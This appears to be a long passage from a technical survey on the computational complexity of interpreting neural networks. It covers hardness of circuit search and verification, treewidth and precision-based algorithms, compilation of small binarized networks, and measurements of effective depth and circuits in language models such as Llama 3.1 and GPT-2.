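The formula overstates the count because it omits a factor that depends on d. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the exact maximum is 5,051 regions with two inputs, about 79 million with five and about 7 × 10^20 with twenty. Enumerating the regions for twenty inputs at a billion per second would take about 22,000 years.

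Froese and colleagues prove that this method is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis states that solving 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves three variables, takes time exponential in the number of variables m. This rules out running times such as 2^√m. If the hypothesis is true, finding a clique of size k in a graph with n nodes takes time n raised to a power that grows in proportion to k. The clique network has one input per colour, so the exponent for positivity must grow in proportion to the input dimension d.

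The proof of this lower bound assumes the hypothesis. The W[h]-hardness result rules out an FPT algorithm under the weaker assumption that FPT and W[1] differ.

A small d helps only if depth is also limited, because a deep network can extract many choices from one input. For example, the input 472 can encode the choice of items 4, 7 and 2 from three lists of ten. The first hidden layer counts how many of the thresholds 100, 200, ..., 900 the input reaches, which gives 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, from which the next layer extracts 7 in the same way, leaving 2. The remaining layers test whether the choices satisfy a formula. Froese and colleagues use this construction to prove that positivity is NP-hard for networks with a single input and unlimited depth.

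### A query that is tractable for one layer

A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, so it loses no information about its input. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that testing one ReLU layer for injectivity is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d. The paper's algorithm takes about (d + 1)^d steps, times a polynomial in the size of the layer.

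A layer is not injective if, at some point in the input space, the input can move in a direction that changes no active neuron's output. The algorithm searches for such a point by choosing, one at a time, which neurons are active there. For inputs of dimension d, Helly's theorem from geometry guarantees that the algorithm can always find a list of at most d + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be active. It tries each in turn. Each choice adds a neuron that responds to a new direction. After d choices, the chosen neurons respond to every direction, so the algorithm abandons that branch of the search.

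This bound is 9 for d = 2, 7,776 for d = 5 and about 3 × 10^26 for d = 20, however many neurons the layer has. If 10^20 steps is the practical limit, the bound stays within it for up to 16 inputs.

With two hidden layers, deciding injectivity is no longer fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the input dimension d unless FPT = W[1]. Froese and colleagues show this by taking a network for which it is hard to decide whether any output is positive, and building a second network that is not injective exactly when the first has a positive output. Testing each layer separately can still show that a network is injective, because a network is injective if all its layers are. But a network can be injective even if one of its layers is not. When testing a later layer, d is the width of the previous layer rather than the network's input dimension.

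### How much depth trained transformers use

Language models have dozens of layers but may not use them all to build up a long computation. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so researchers can measure how much each layer adds and what changes when they skip it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports such measurements, mainly for Llama 3.1 70B, with most tests run on ten grade-school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the network, the layers' contributions drop sharply relative to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on the computations of later layers and almost none on the processing of later words. However, it affects the word the model is currently predicting about as much as skipping an earlier layer does. The second half seems mostly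 to refine that prediction.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the model uses more layers for harder problems or questions that require more reasoning steps. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the separately trained 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers.

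Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, estimated where this shift happens in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. One estimate is the layer where the model stops mostly erasing what is in the residual stream and starts strengthening it. On a test of everyday language understanding, this layer was 56 to 69 percent of the way through the network at every model size. Neither training on long chains of reasoning nor harder mathematics problems moved it consistently deeper.

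But the result depends on the measure. For the 32B base model, which has 64 layers, this estimate gives an effective depth of 43. Two other estimates, based on how soon the model's intermediate predictions resemble its final one, give 60 and 61. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. One of them gives a 1.5B model an effective depth of 20 on the language test, 1 on grade-school mathematics and 24 on competition problems.

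*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes the same pattern in models of protein sequences, where it grows stronger with scale. But it is not inevitable. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) presents evidence from a relational reasoning task that some models reach plausible answers in earlier layers when the task is easier. The evidence is strongest for models trained with fewer constraints, which also use more layers to combine information. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) shows that later layers do more indispensable work in models that gain layers during training or apply the same layers repeatedly. These methods aim to make better use of depth, which conflicts with the goal of keeping computation shallow.

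Underused depth would help most if the late layers worked independently. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes one such possibility, in which the layers act like an ensemble whose errors average out. One could then place two layers of n neurons side by side as a single layer of 2n. With five inputs and n = 100, this would reduce the bound on the number of regions from 10^20 to about 3 × 10^11. But the experiments show only that late layers depend weakly on one another, so the rearranged network would only approximate the original. Even the smallest Qwen model has 16 effective layers out of 28 by the first estimate, far more than the one or two hidden layers at which the hardness results begin.

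### Whether low-dimensional data would help

The d in these theorems is the number of inputs to the network, which is 784 for a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image. The data may vary in far fewer independent ways, and the number of those ways is called their intrinsic dimension. For example, pictures of one object turning on a fixed axis form a one-dimensional curve in the space of all images, because a single angle determines every pixel. Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that intrinsic dimension is low as a reason to study small d, but they do not measure it for any dataset.

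Even if the assumption is correct, the intrinsic dimension r can replace d only in special cases. If the data lie exactly on a flat r-dimensional surface, one can describe each input by r coordinates and absorb the change of coordinates into the first layer's weights. This does not work for a curved surface. If a second ReLU network can generate the curved surface from r numbers, one can attach it in front of the first. The combined network has only r inputs but the hidden layers of both networks. With r = 5 and two hidden layers of 100 neurons in each network, the bound on the number of regions is 10^40.

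Restricting a query to the data's surface also weakens the answer, because a circuit that matches the network there may fail on unusual inputs, such as those an attacker designs. A global query is meant to cover those inputs too.

The relevant inputs for a query about the later layers of a transformer are the residual stream activations. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the width of the stream may be a bottleneck, because late layers that work independently need the stream to hold all their information at once. This is an inference, not a measurement of intrinsic dimension, but it gives no reason to expect the activations to occupy only a few dimensions.

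### Combining depth with other limits

Limiting depth is more useful when input dimension or width is also limited. A computer can enumerate every region of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Limiting both depth and width also makes an exhaustive circuit search feasible, but only in a tiny network. Four layers of ten units have about 10^12 subsets of units, which would take 18 minutes to test at a billion per second. With 100 units per layer, there are about 10^120 subsets.

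Designers can also restrict the weights. In an input-convex network, every weight after the first layer is zero or positive. For such networks of any depth, Froese and colleagues can compute how sharply the output can respond to a change in the input. This takes polynomial time under one way of measuring the change, and about 2^d steps times a polynomial under another. The factor 2^d is only about a million for d = 20. In ordinary networks, both computations are W[1]-hard in d even with a single hidden layer. However, input-convex networks can represent only convex functions, which excludes the spikes in the clique construction.

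## Width, treewidth and numerical precision

A network can have many layers and still be narrow. If every layer has four units, even a thousand-layer network passes only four numbers from each layer to the next, and a search for a circuit can exploit that. The hardness theorems of Adolfi and colleagues leave this case open, because their proofs use networks built from large graphs, and those networks are wide. Treewidth extends the idea of narrowness from layers to any pattern of connections. Low width and low treewidth both help much more when the network's activations also have limited precision.

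### How treewidth works

In graph theory, a tree is a connected graph without cycles. Many problems that are hard on general graphs are easy on trees, because removing one node splits the tree into pieces that an algorithm can handle separately. The treewidth of any graph measures how many nodes an algorithm must consider at once to handle that graph in the same way.

*Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard definition of treewidth, which covers a graph with overlapping sets of nodes, called bags, arranged in a tree. The two ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given node must be connected in the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any arrangement. Subtracting one gives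 trees a treewidth of 1.

In the six-neuron network, hidden neuron q reads only the input b, while p and r read both a and b. If we call the output neuron o, three bags in a row cover all the connections:

{a, p, r} – {b, p, r, o} – {b, q, o}

The left bag covers the connections from a. The middle bag covers those from b to p and r, and from p and r to the output. The right bag covers the two connections of q. The largest bag has four nodes, so the treewidth is at most 3. It is also at least 3, because merging two joined nodes never raises the treewidth, and merging a into p and q into b leaves four nodes that are all joined to one another, which have treewidth 3.

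The left and middle bags share neurons p and r, and removing those two cuts neuron a off from the rest of the network. An algorithm that has processed neuron a therefore needs to store only its results for p and r. Low treewidth means that small separators like this one exist throughout the graph.

If every layer has w units and each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it, the treewidth is between w and 2w − 1. The upper bound holds because one bag for each pair of neighbouring layers covers all the connections, and each of these bags holds 2w units. For the lower bound, in any arrangement where no bag lies wholly inside a neighbouring one, a bag at the tip of the tree contains some unit that appears in no other bag. That bag must therefore contain all of the unit's neighbours. Every unit has at least w neighbours, so the bag holds at least w + 1 units.

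For fully connected networks, width and treewidth differ by at most a factor of two, regardless of depth. A network with a thousand layers of four units each has a treewidth of at most 7.

### Searching one layer at a time

A narrow network allows a much faster search for the minimum sufficient circuit on a given input. The algorithm below is an original derivation, not a published theorem. Suppose the network has L hidden layers of w units, and each activation is stored in b bits, so it can take 2^b values. The inputs and the output always stay in the circuit, and ablating a unit sets its activation to zero.

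The later layers depend on the earlier ones only through the current layer's activations. If two choices of units in the first five layers lead to the same activations in layer five, we can forget the choice that uses more units. The search therefore keeps a table of activation lists, with the fewest units needed to reach each:

1. Run the first hidden layer on the input. For each subset of its units, record the resulting activations, with zeros for the ablated units, and the number of units kept.
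2. For each list in the table, compute what the next layer's units would output, and try every subset of them. When two routes lead to the same list, keep the cheaper one. Repeat this for every layer.
3. Compute the output for each list that remains after the last hidden layer, and take the cheapest one that gives the full network's output.

For example, in the network that encodes the four-node graph with edges AB, AC, BC and CD, all activations on the given input are 0 or 1. In one list after the edge layer, AB, AC and BC are active and CD is inactive. The search can reach this list by keeping those three edge neurons with node neurons A, B and C, which takes six units, or with all four node neurons, which takes seven, so it records six. Every other list that keeps the output on takes at least seven units, so the minimum circuit has six hidden units, or eight with the input and output.

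The table has at most 2^(bw) lists, and for each list the search tries 2^w subsets of the next layer. The total is about L × 2^((b+1)w) steps, if computing one layer counts as one step. For w = 4 and b = 8, this is 2^36 steps per layer, or about 7 × 10^10. A network with 100 such layers would take about two hours at a billion steps per second, while testing every subset of its 400 units would take about 10^120 steps. For b = 8 and w = 768, the width of the residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 model, the search would take 2^6912 steps per layer, or about 10^2080.

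| Bits per activation (b) | Largest width for which a layer takes at most 10^20 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 16 | 3 |

The table of activations saves work only in deep networks. Exhaustive search takes 2^(Lw) steps, so the layer-by-layer method is faster when the network has more than about b + 1 layers. In a shallower network, different choices may rarely lead to the same activations.

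The same method works along a tree of bags. A unit's inputs may then lie in several bags, so the table must also record each unit's partial incoming sum. If these partial sums have limited precision too, the local query is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in treewidth and the number of bits together. This covers some networks with wide layers, as long as their connections are tree-like.

For a circuit that must work on every input, each entry in the table must list the activations for all inputs at once. A network of width 4 with a single input and 4-bit values has 16 possible inputs, so the table could need 2^256 entries, or about 10^77. The local search on that network takes about a million steps per layer. The algorithm for the global query is therefore useless in practice, although the query is still FPT in width and precision because depth enters the bound only as a factor.

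### Compiling a network into an easier form

The layer-by-layer search answers one query about one input. Knowledge compilation instead translates a whole function once into a form that makes many queries easy to answer. It usually starts from a Boolean circuit, a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates, which is different from the circuits discussed so far. A network whose numbers all have limited precision can be written as a Boolean circuit, because a few gates can carry out each addition and multiplication.

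Two restrictions make a Boolean circuit easy to query. The inputs of an AND gate must share no variables, and no two inputs of an OR gate may be true at once. One can then count the variable settings that make the circuit true by multiplying at each AND gate and adding at each OR gate. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that is on when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. It is on if C is off and at least one of A and B is on, which covers three settings, or if all three are on, which covers one. These two cases cannot both hold, so the neuron is on for 3 + 1 = 4 of the eight settings.

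Amarilli and colleagues prove that a Boolean circuit of treewidth k compiles into such a form in time proportional to its size times a function that is singly exponential in k. Given a suitable arrangement of bags, this factor is roughly 2^(4k), which is about a million for k = 5 and 10^18 for k = 15. Their algorithm considers every combination of values for the gates in a bag and tracks which values it has justified. For instance, if it sets an OR gate to true, it must later find a true input to that gate. An earlier theorem by Bova and Szeider had a doubly exponential factor and did not give a method for constructing the result.

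Finding the best arrangement of bags is NP-hard. It takes linear time when k is fixed, but the constant is so large that Amarilli and colleagues recommend heuristics in practice.

They also prove that for every formula without negation in which each clause is short and each variable occurs only a few times, the compiled form must be exponentially large in the treewidth. Most earlier lower bounds applied only to specially chosen families. Within this class, treewidth therefore determines how large the compiled form must be, and a better algorithm would not avoid the exponential growth. This need not hold for a trained network, whose function may have a simpler description than one would expect from its wiring.

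*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general method for Boolean circuits. The problems are finding the smallest sufficient reason for a prediction, finding the smallest set of features whose change would flip the prediction, and two global versions of these problems. All four are FPT in rank-width, which is bounded whenever treewidth is. The theorem allows only a constant number of majority gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. A neuron with two-valued weights and activations is in effect a majority gate, so the theorem does not directly cover networks with many such neurons.

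The proof expresses the definition of an explanation as a fixed-length logical formula and applies a general algorithm for such formulas. The definition of a sufficient circuit can be written the same way, with gates in place of neurons. So finding the smallest sufficient set of gates is FPT in treewidth, even for the global query, which is Sigma-2-complete in general.

General algorithms of this kind can be extremely slow. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) applies a similarly general result, Courcelle's theorem, to a step in finding optimal weights for a network. The running time is linear in the number of neurons, but its dependence on the architecture's treewidth is nonelementary, meaning it can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

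### Binarized networks

The most detailed results on width concern binarized networks. Because every weight and activation is −1 or +1, each neuron does nothing more than count. It is on when at least R of its inputs match the signs of its weights. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* uses the largest such R as its measure of sparsity and classifies the computation of SHAP as follows:

| Structural parameter | Complexity of computing SHAP |
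|---|---|
| Depth | para-NP-hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Width | XP |
| Width and largest R | FPT |

The algorithm compiles the network into a chain of small tables, one for each input feature, in time R^W multiplied by a polynomial, where W is the width. The factor R^W arises because reading the inputs one at a time requires keeping a running count for each of W neurons, and a count no longer matters once it reaches R. With R = 10, there are 10,000 combinations of counts for four neurons and 10^20 for twenty. R can be as large as the number of inputs to a neuron, so a limit on width alone gives only an XP algorithm.

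Training can help keep R small. According to the same paper, Jia and Rinard found that constraining R during training makes formal verification more efficient. However, the width must also be small, and the theorem covers SHAP rather than circuits.

### Why precision matters even for one neuron

A single neuron connected to its inputs forms a star, which is a tree and so has treewidth 1. Compiling it can still take exponential time if its weights have many digits. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, cite an earlier proof that some functions that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as such a neuron does, require exponentially large decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that check the variables in a fixed order and can merge branches. Likewise, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* notes that computing SHAP is intractable for a single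 sigmoid neuron with two-valued inputs if its weights are not quantized (rounded to a few possible values).

A decision diagram for a neuron has to track the weighted sum of the inputs read so far. If every weight is different and has many digits, nearly every combination of inputs can give a different sum. If the weights are small whole numbers, many combinations give the same sum, and the diagram can merge them. For a neuron with n inputs and real-valued weights, Shi and colleagues bound the diagram's size at about 2^(n/2) nodes. For whole-number weights, their bound is about n times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. With 256 inputs, the bound is about 3 × 10^38 nodes for real weights and around ten million for whole-number weights of up to two digits.

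They tested this on single neurons trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. Accuracy was about 97.8 percent with the weights rounded to one digit and 98.6 percent with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Two digits were enough for the task, so most of the precision that made the neuron hard to compile added little accuracy.

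Another option is to accept an approximate diagram. Chubarian and colleagues describe a method for compiling certain probabilistic classifiers of bounded treewidth into one. The method measures error over the inputs to which the classifier assigns high probability, so the diagram may be wrong on rare inputs, which makes it less useful for ruling out unusual failures.

### Compiling small trained networks

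Shi and colleagues also ran some of the earliest experiments in compiling whole networks. They trained small image classifiers on pairs of digits, then replaced each neuron's smooth activation function with a step function, so every neuron outputs 0 or 1. A network that told zeros from ones with 98.74 percent accuracy compiled into a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The diagram gives the network's exact output for all 2^256 possible images.

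With the diagram, they could answer global queries that would otherwise require checking every image. Two networks that distinguished ones from twos had similar accuracies, 98.18 and 96.93 percent. But averaged over all possible images, flipping the first network's decision took 11.77 pixel changes, while flipping the second's took only 3.62. For one image of a zero, the diagram showed that three white pixels were enough to guarantee the answer "zero". The researchers then filled in the other pixels so that the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero.

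The wiring of these networks probably made them easier to compile. Each unit in the first layer reads a 3 by 3 block of pixels, and each unit in the second reads a 2 by 2 block of first-layer units. The nine second-layer units therefore cover nine patches of the image, and neighbouring patches share only one row or column of pixels. Fixing the values of those shared pixels separates one patch from the next, whereas a fully connected layer on the same image would have no such separators. The final neuron reads only nine values.

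So trained networks can be accurate and easy to analyze when they combine local connections with two-valued activations. But the task was very simple, and the networks were tiny even by 2020 standards.

### One number can carry a whole formula

If activations can have unlimited precision, even a narrow network can be hard to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1, and proves that deciding whether any input makes the output zero is NP-complete even if no layer has more than four units. Froese and colleagues had already shown that questions like this are NP-hard for deep networks with a single input. At width 1 the problem takes only polynomial time, because the output is monotonic in the input and has few linear pieces. The complexity at widths 2 and 3 is unknown.

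Like the earlier proof, this one stores many choices in the digits of one input. The choices here are true-or-false values, written in base 4 with 1 for true and 3 for false. For the formula "(y₁ or not y₂) and (not y₁ or y₂)", setting y₁ to true and y₂ to false gives the digits 1 and 3, so the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. To read a digit, the network multiplies the number by four and subtracts the leading digit, then adds that digit back at the end of the number. It also keeps a flag, which it sets to 3/4 at the start of each clause and lowers to 0 if the clause is true.

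| Step | Digit read | Number afterwards | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start clause 1 | – | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read y₁ | 1 (true) | 13/16 | 0 |
| Read y₂ | 3 (false) | 7/16 | 0 |
| Start clause 2 | – | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read y₁ | 1 (true) | 13/16 | 3/4 |
| Read y₂ | 3 (false) | 7/16 | 3/4 |

The flag stays up because the second clause is false. If both variables are true, the input is 5/16, both clauses are true and the output is 0. (When an earlier clause has failed, the network stores that fact in the flag's later digits.)

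The digits 1 and 3 leave gaps between valid codes. Codes that begin with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and codes that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from one digit to another at a single point, but it can change its answer gradually between 1/2 and 3/4.

The construction so far needs only three units per layer, but it works only if the input is a valid code. A verifier must consider every number between 0 and 1, including those that are not valid codes. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a part that repeatedly removes the leading digit and produces an error if that digit is neither 1 nor 3. A fourth unit carries this error to the end, where the network adds it to the number of failed clauses. The final output is 0 for some input if the formula can be satisfied, and at least 1/2 for every input if it cannot.

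The construction also shows that checking a global circuit is hard in narrow networks. Suppose we add a neuron that computes ReLU(1/2 − output) and make its value the new output. The new network outputs zero everywhere exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A circuit with all hidden units ablated outputs zero everywhere. Deciding whether this empty circuit matches the network on every input is therefore coNP-hard at width 4.

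All of this depends on numbers with very many digits. An input needs at least one bit per variable to distinguish all the assignments, and the full construction needs far more. For a formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses, the part that detects invalid codes uses a slope of 4^9722, which takes more than 19,000 bits to write. Yet a computer could solve this formula by trying about a million assignments. If the input had only 16 bits, one could run the network on all 65,536 possible inputs.

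### Rounding errors and repeated layers

Verifying narrow networks remains hard even when some error in the output is allowed. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, consider a version of the problem in which the answer has to be right only when the output is clearly inside or clearly outside a tolerance. This version is still NP-complete for networks of width 6 with common smooth activation functions, such as tanh and GELU.

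Rounding inside the network has a much greater effect. Reading each digit multiplies the stored number by four, along with any earlier rounding error. After eight digits, an error of one part in 65,536, typical of a 16-bit number, grows to fill the whole range from 0 to 1, so the network cannot read a formula with hundreds of variables from one activation.

Precision matters even more when a model applies the same layers repeatedly. The same paper shows that a block of width 4, run repeatedly on its own output, can simulate any computer program. With unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network will ever reach a given set of outputs. But a block with 8-bit activations has only 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible states, so any run must start to repeat within that many steps. One can therefore answer the question for a given starting point by running the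 block until a state recurs.

Training could also prevent a network from amplifying small differences. Some methods keep each repeated step from increasing the distance between two sets of activations. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm expect, but have not proved, that this would rule out the hardest cases, because a network that cannot amplify small differences cannot read successive digits.

### Width and precision in language models

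Large language models increasingly meet the condition on precision but are far from meeting the one on width. Developers often round a trained model's weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and some also round the activations to 8 bits. Only the precision of the activations matters for the layer-by-layer search, so rounding the weights alone leaves b unchanged. Hardware also usually adds up the products of weights and activations at higher precision before rounding the result.

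The residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers at each position, and each MLP block has 28,672 hidden units. Every hidden unit takes the whole stream as input, so by the argument for fully connected layers the treewidth is at least 8,192. Even if each number were a single bit, a table of possible streams at one position could need 2^8192 entries, or about 10^2466. Reducing activations from 16 bits to 8 halves the exponent of the table's size, but the exponent would have to fall by a factor of more than a hundred to make the table practical.

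Attention makes the problem worse, because the search must track the streams at every position that later layers will use. For a prompt of 100 words, this can mean hundreds of thousands of numbers.

The table contains only activations that some choice of units produces, and there may be far fewer of these than the bound allows. One could also merge nearly identical lists of activations, but this would make the search approximate, and it would work only if later layers did not amplify the differences. A limit on amplification would then be useful in ordinary networks too, though the number of distinct lists might still be enormous.

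### Sparse connections and high treewidth

Removing connections can never raise a network's treewidth, but a sparse network can still have a high one. *Treewidth of Erdös-Rényi Random Graphs, Random Intersection Graphs, and Scale-Free Random Graphs* (2009) cites a proof that if a graph's edges are chosen at random and there are more than 1.18 per node, its treewidth is almost certainly proportional to the number of nodes as the graph grows. Each edge has two ends, so this is an average of only 2.36 connections per node.

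The reason is that random connections link distant parts of the graph. Removing any small set of nodes leaves most of the graph connected, so there are no small separators. In a square grid, by contrast, each node is joined only to its immediate neighbours. A grid of a million nodes has up to four connections per node and a treewidth of 1,000, because a single row or column separates one side from the other. This is still far too high for the algorithms above, but a random graph with as many nodes and connections would have a treewidth proportional to the number of nodes.

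Weight-sparse transformers, in which training sets most weights to zero, need not have low treewidth. Their treewidth depends on which connections remain, and these are unlikely to be random. Few researchers, if any, have measured the treewidth of trained networks.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports a related measure, the n-cut, for image classifiers from which the researchers had removed many connections. The n-cut is low when a network's units split into groups with little connection weight between them. The researchers compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. Every network trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, as did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only one network in ten did, and five in ten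 had a higher n-cut than all their shuffled copies.

These results suggest that, on some tasks, training produces connections that are easier to separate than random ones. But a low n-cut does not imply low treewidth. The n-cut depends on the size of the weights, so many weak connections between two groups can have little effect on it, while treewidth depends on every connection that is not exactly zero. Each group may also be densely connected inside, and low treewidth requires small separators within groups as well as between them.

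Researchers could estimate the treewidth of a pruned network without computing it exactly, which is NP-hard. Any arrangement of bags that a heuristic finds gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, they can repeatedly delete the unit with the fewest remaining connections and record the largest number of connections any unit had when it was deleted. If that number is 500, the treewidth is at least 500, and no arrangement of bags will make these algorithms practical for that network.

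## Small circuits and few connections per neuron

Sparse connections can make a small circuit easier to find, even though they don't guarantee low treewidth. Neither sparsity nor small size is enough by itself, because a small circuit can be hard to locate among dense connections and a sparse network can require a large circuit.

### Searching for a small circuit

A brute-force search that tests every set of up to k units in a network of n units takes about n^k steps. For n = 10,000 and k = 12, there are about 2 × 10^39 sets. The local query is W[1]-hard in circuit size, and the same hardness for global circuits follows from the clique network of Adolfi and colleagues. That network has a single input, which is either 0 or 1. When the input is 0, the output stays off whichever units remain, so a circuit that works on 1 works on both.

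Practitioners avoid the plain search by scoring each unit or connection separately, usually by how much its removal would change the output, and keeping those with the highest scores. This can fail completely in the clique network. Suppose every node of the graph has ten edges. Removing any node neuron turns off ten edge neurons and lowers the output neuron's total by 10, whether or not the node is in the clique. Removing any edge neuron lowers the total by 1. All node neurons therefore get the same score, as do all edge neurons. The circuit's neurons differ from the others only in how they work together, so the ranking gives no information about where the clique is.

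### Sparse connections with a large circuit

Deciding positivity stays hard even when each hidden neuron is connected to only one or two inputs, as in the network of Froese and colleagues, or to at most three in a version without biases. The output neuron, however, is connected to every hidden neuron.

Limiting each neuron to a few connections also does not make circuit search easy. The following argument is an original derivation, not a published theorem. In the clique network, each node neuron has one input, each edge neuron has two, and the output neuron takes input from every edge neuron. We can reduce the output neuron's number of inputs by inserting summing neurons, each of which adds two values and passes on the result. A smaller circuit might then leave out some summing neurons. To prevent this, we give each summing neuron a bias larger than the number of edges in the graph and raise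 the output neuron's threshold by the total of these biases, so that active edge neurons cannot make up for a missing summing neuron.

In the graph with edges AB, AC, BC and CD, one summing neuron adds AB and AC, and the other adds BC and CD. Each has a bias of 5 and so a value of 7, which gives the output neuron a total of 14. The output neuron turns on at 13, the sum of 10 from the biases and 3 for the edges of a triangle. If either summing neuron is removed, the total is at most 7, so the circuit needs both. The smallest circuit again contains A, B, C and the three edges between them, and now has ten of the twelve units.

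No neuron in this network takes input from more than two others, and the construction works for every graph, so the local query is NP-hard even when connections are this sparse. But the circuit is no longer small. A graph with 1,000 edges needs 998 summing neurons, all of which belong to the circuit.

### Limiting both at once

An exhaustive search takes much less computation if the circuit is small and each unit receives connections from few others. This is also an original derivation, although it relies on a published counting theorem. Suppose the network has one output unit, and every unit receives connections from at most D hidden units. We want to find the smallest circuit that is sufficient on a given input. Let k be the number of hidden units in that circuit, plus one for the output unit. The network's inputs are always kept, so k doesn't include them.

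A hidden unit in a circuit can affect the output only through a chain of connections within the circuit that leads to the output unit. Every hidden unit in a minimum circuit has such a chain, because removing a unit without one would not change the output. A search for a minimum circuit can therefore start at the output unit and work backwards, each time adding a unit that feeds directly into one already in the circuit.

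For example, let D = 2 and k = 3. The output unit reads x and y, x reads x₁ and x₂, and y reads y₁ and y₂. The search has to test only five circuits, each made up of the output unit and one of these pairs: {x, y}, {x, x₁}, {x, x₂}, {y, y₁} or {y, y₂}. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, the plain search would test 499,500 pairs.

*Left and right convergence of graphs with bounded degree* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2010) gives an upper bound on the number of connected sets of k nodes that contain a given node, in graphs where each node has at most D neighbours. The bound is the number of ways to choose k − 1 things from kD, divided by k. For D = 2 and k = 3 this gives 15/3 = 5, as in the example. The bound also holds when D counts only the units that a unit reads, because the search never follows connections forwards. A unit can therefore send its value to thousands of others without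 raising the bound.

Patel and Regts (*Computing the number of induced copies of a fixed graph*, 2017) use a simpler bound, (eD)^(k−1)/2, where e is about 2.718. They also show how to list all the connected sets by extending each smaller set by one neighbouring node and discarding duplicates. Once we have worked out what the inputs contribute to each unit, testing one candidate circuit takes at most about kD multiplications. The local query is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in k and D together, with a running time of about (eD)^k times a polynomial.

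For k = 12 and D = 10, (eD)^k is about 1.6 × 10^17, compared with 2 × 10^39 sets in the plain search of 10,000 units. At a billion tests a second, 1.6 × 10^17 tests take about five years. The tighter bound by Borgs and colleagues is about 10^14 tests, which take 27 hours at the same rate. Neither bound grows with the size of the network.

This is consistent with the hardness theorem of Adolfi and colleagues. In the network in their appendix, the output neuron takes input from every edge neuron, so D grows with the graph, and (eD)^k is not bounded by any function of k alone. Their theorem covers many structural parameters, but not the number of connections per neuron.

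The result makes the search feasible only for small circuits, and the size limit falls as neurons have more connections. If 10^20 tests are feasible, the simple bound (eD)^k allows circuits of up to 13 units when D = 10, 8 when D = 100 and 5 when D = 1,000. It allows four in Llama 3.1 70B, where each MLP neuron takes input from all 8,192 numbers in the residual stream. The bound on the number of candidates also holds for a global query, but checking each candidate is still hard.

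The argument also depends on the circuit being connected. Sufficient circuits are connected or, when there are several output units, may split into pieces that each contain one, so the bound (eD)^k still holds. But the ablation query is a search for units whose removal changes the output, and these can be far apart, for instance when either of two distant units can compensate for the loss of the other. Patel and Regts give an algorithm for counting copies of a small disconnected pattern, but matching a pattern depends only on how the nodes are connected, while the answer to an ablation query also depends on the weights.

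### Testing the first circuits

Whether such a search could be useful depends on how small the circuits in trained models are. Most measurements use units larger than neurons. Researchers treat each MLP block as one component and divide each attention block into its heads, which work in parallel. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and, by one common count, 32,491 edges.

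Two of the best-known circuits were found in this model. One performs indirect object identification. After "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed the bill to", the model should predict "Anna". The other compares years. After "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", the model should assign higher probability to numbers above 32.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the idea that models perform tasks with small circuits like these. They set three strict requirements:

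- On randomly chosen prompts, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers had added at random.

Both GPT-2 circuits failed all three tests, but two circuits that researchers wrote into transformers by hand passed all three. A circuit for continuing repeated text, found in a small transformer, passed the second and third.

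The GPT-2 circuits still matched the model much more closely than random circuits did, even random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole model. But the researchers could remove about half the edges of the year-comparison circuit, and about a fifth of the edges of the other, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model. Published circuit sizes are therefore upper bounds, sometimes loose, on the size of the minimum circuit.

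### Size and faithfulness

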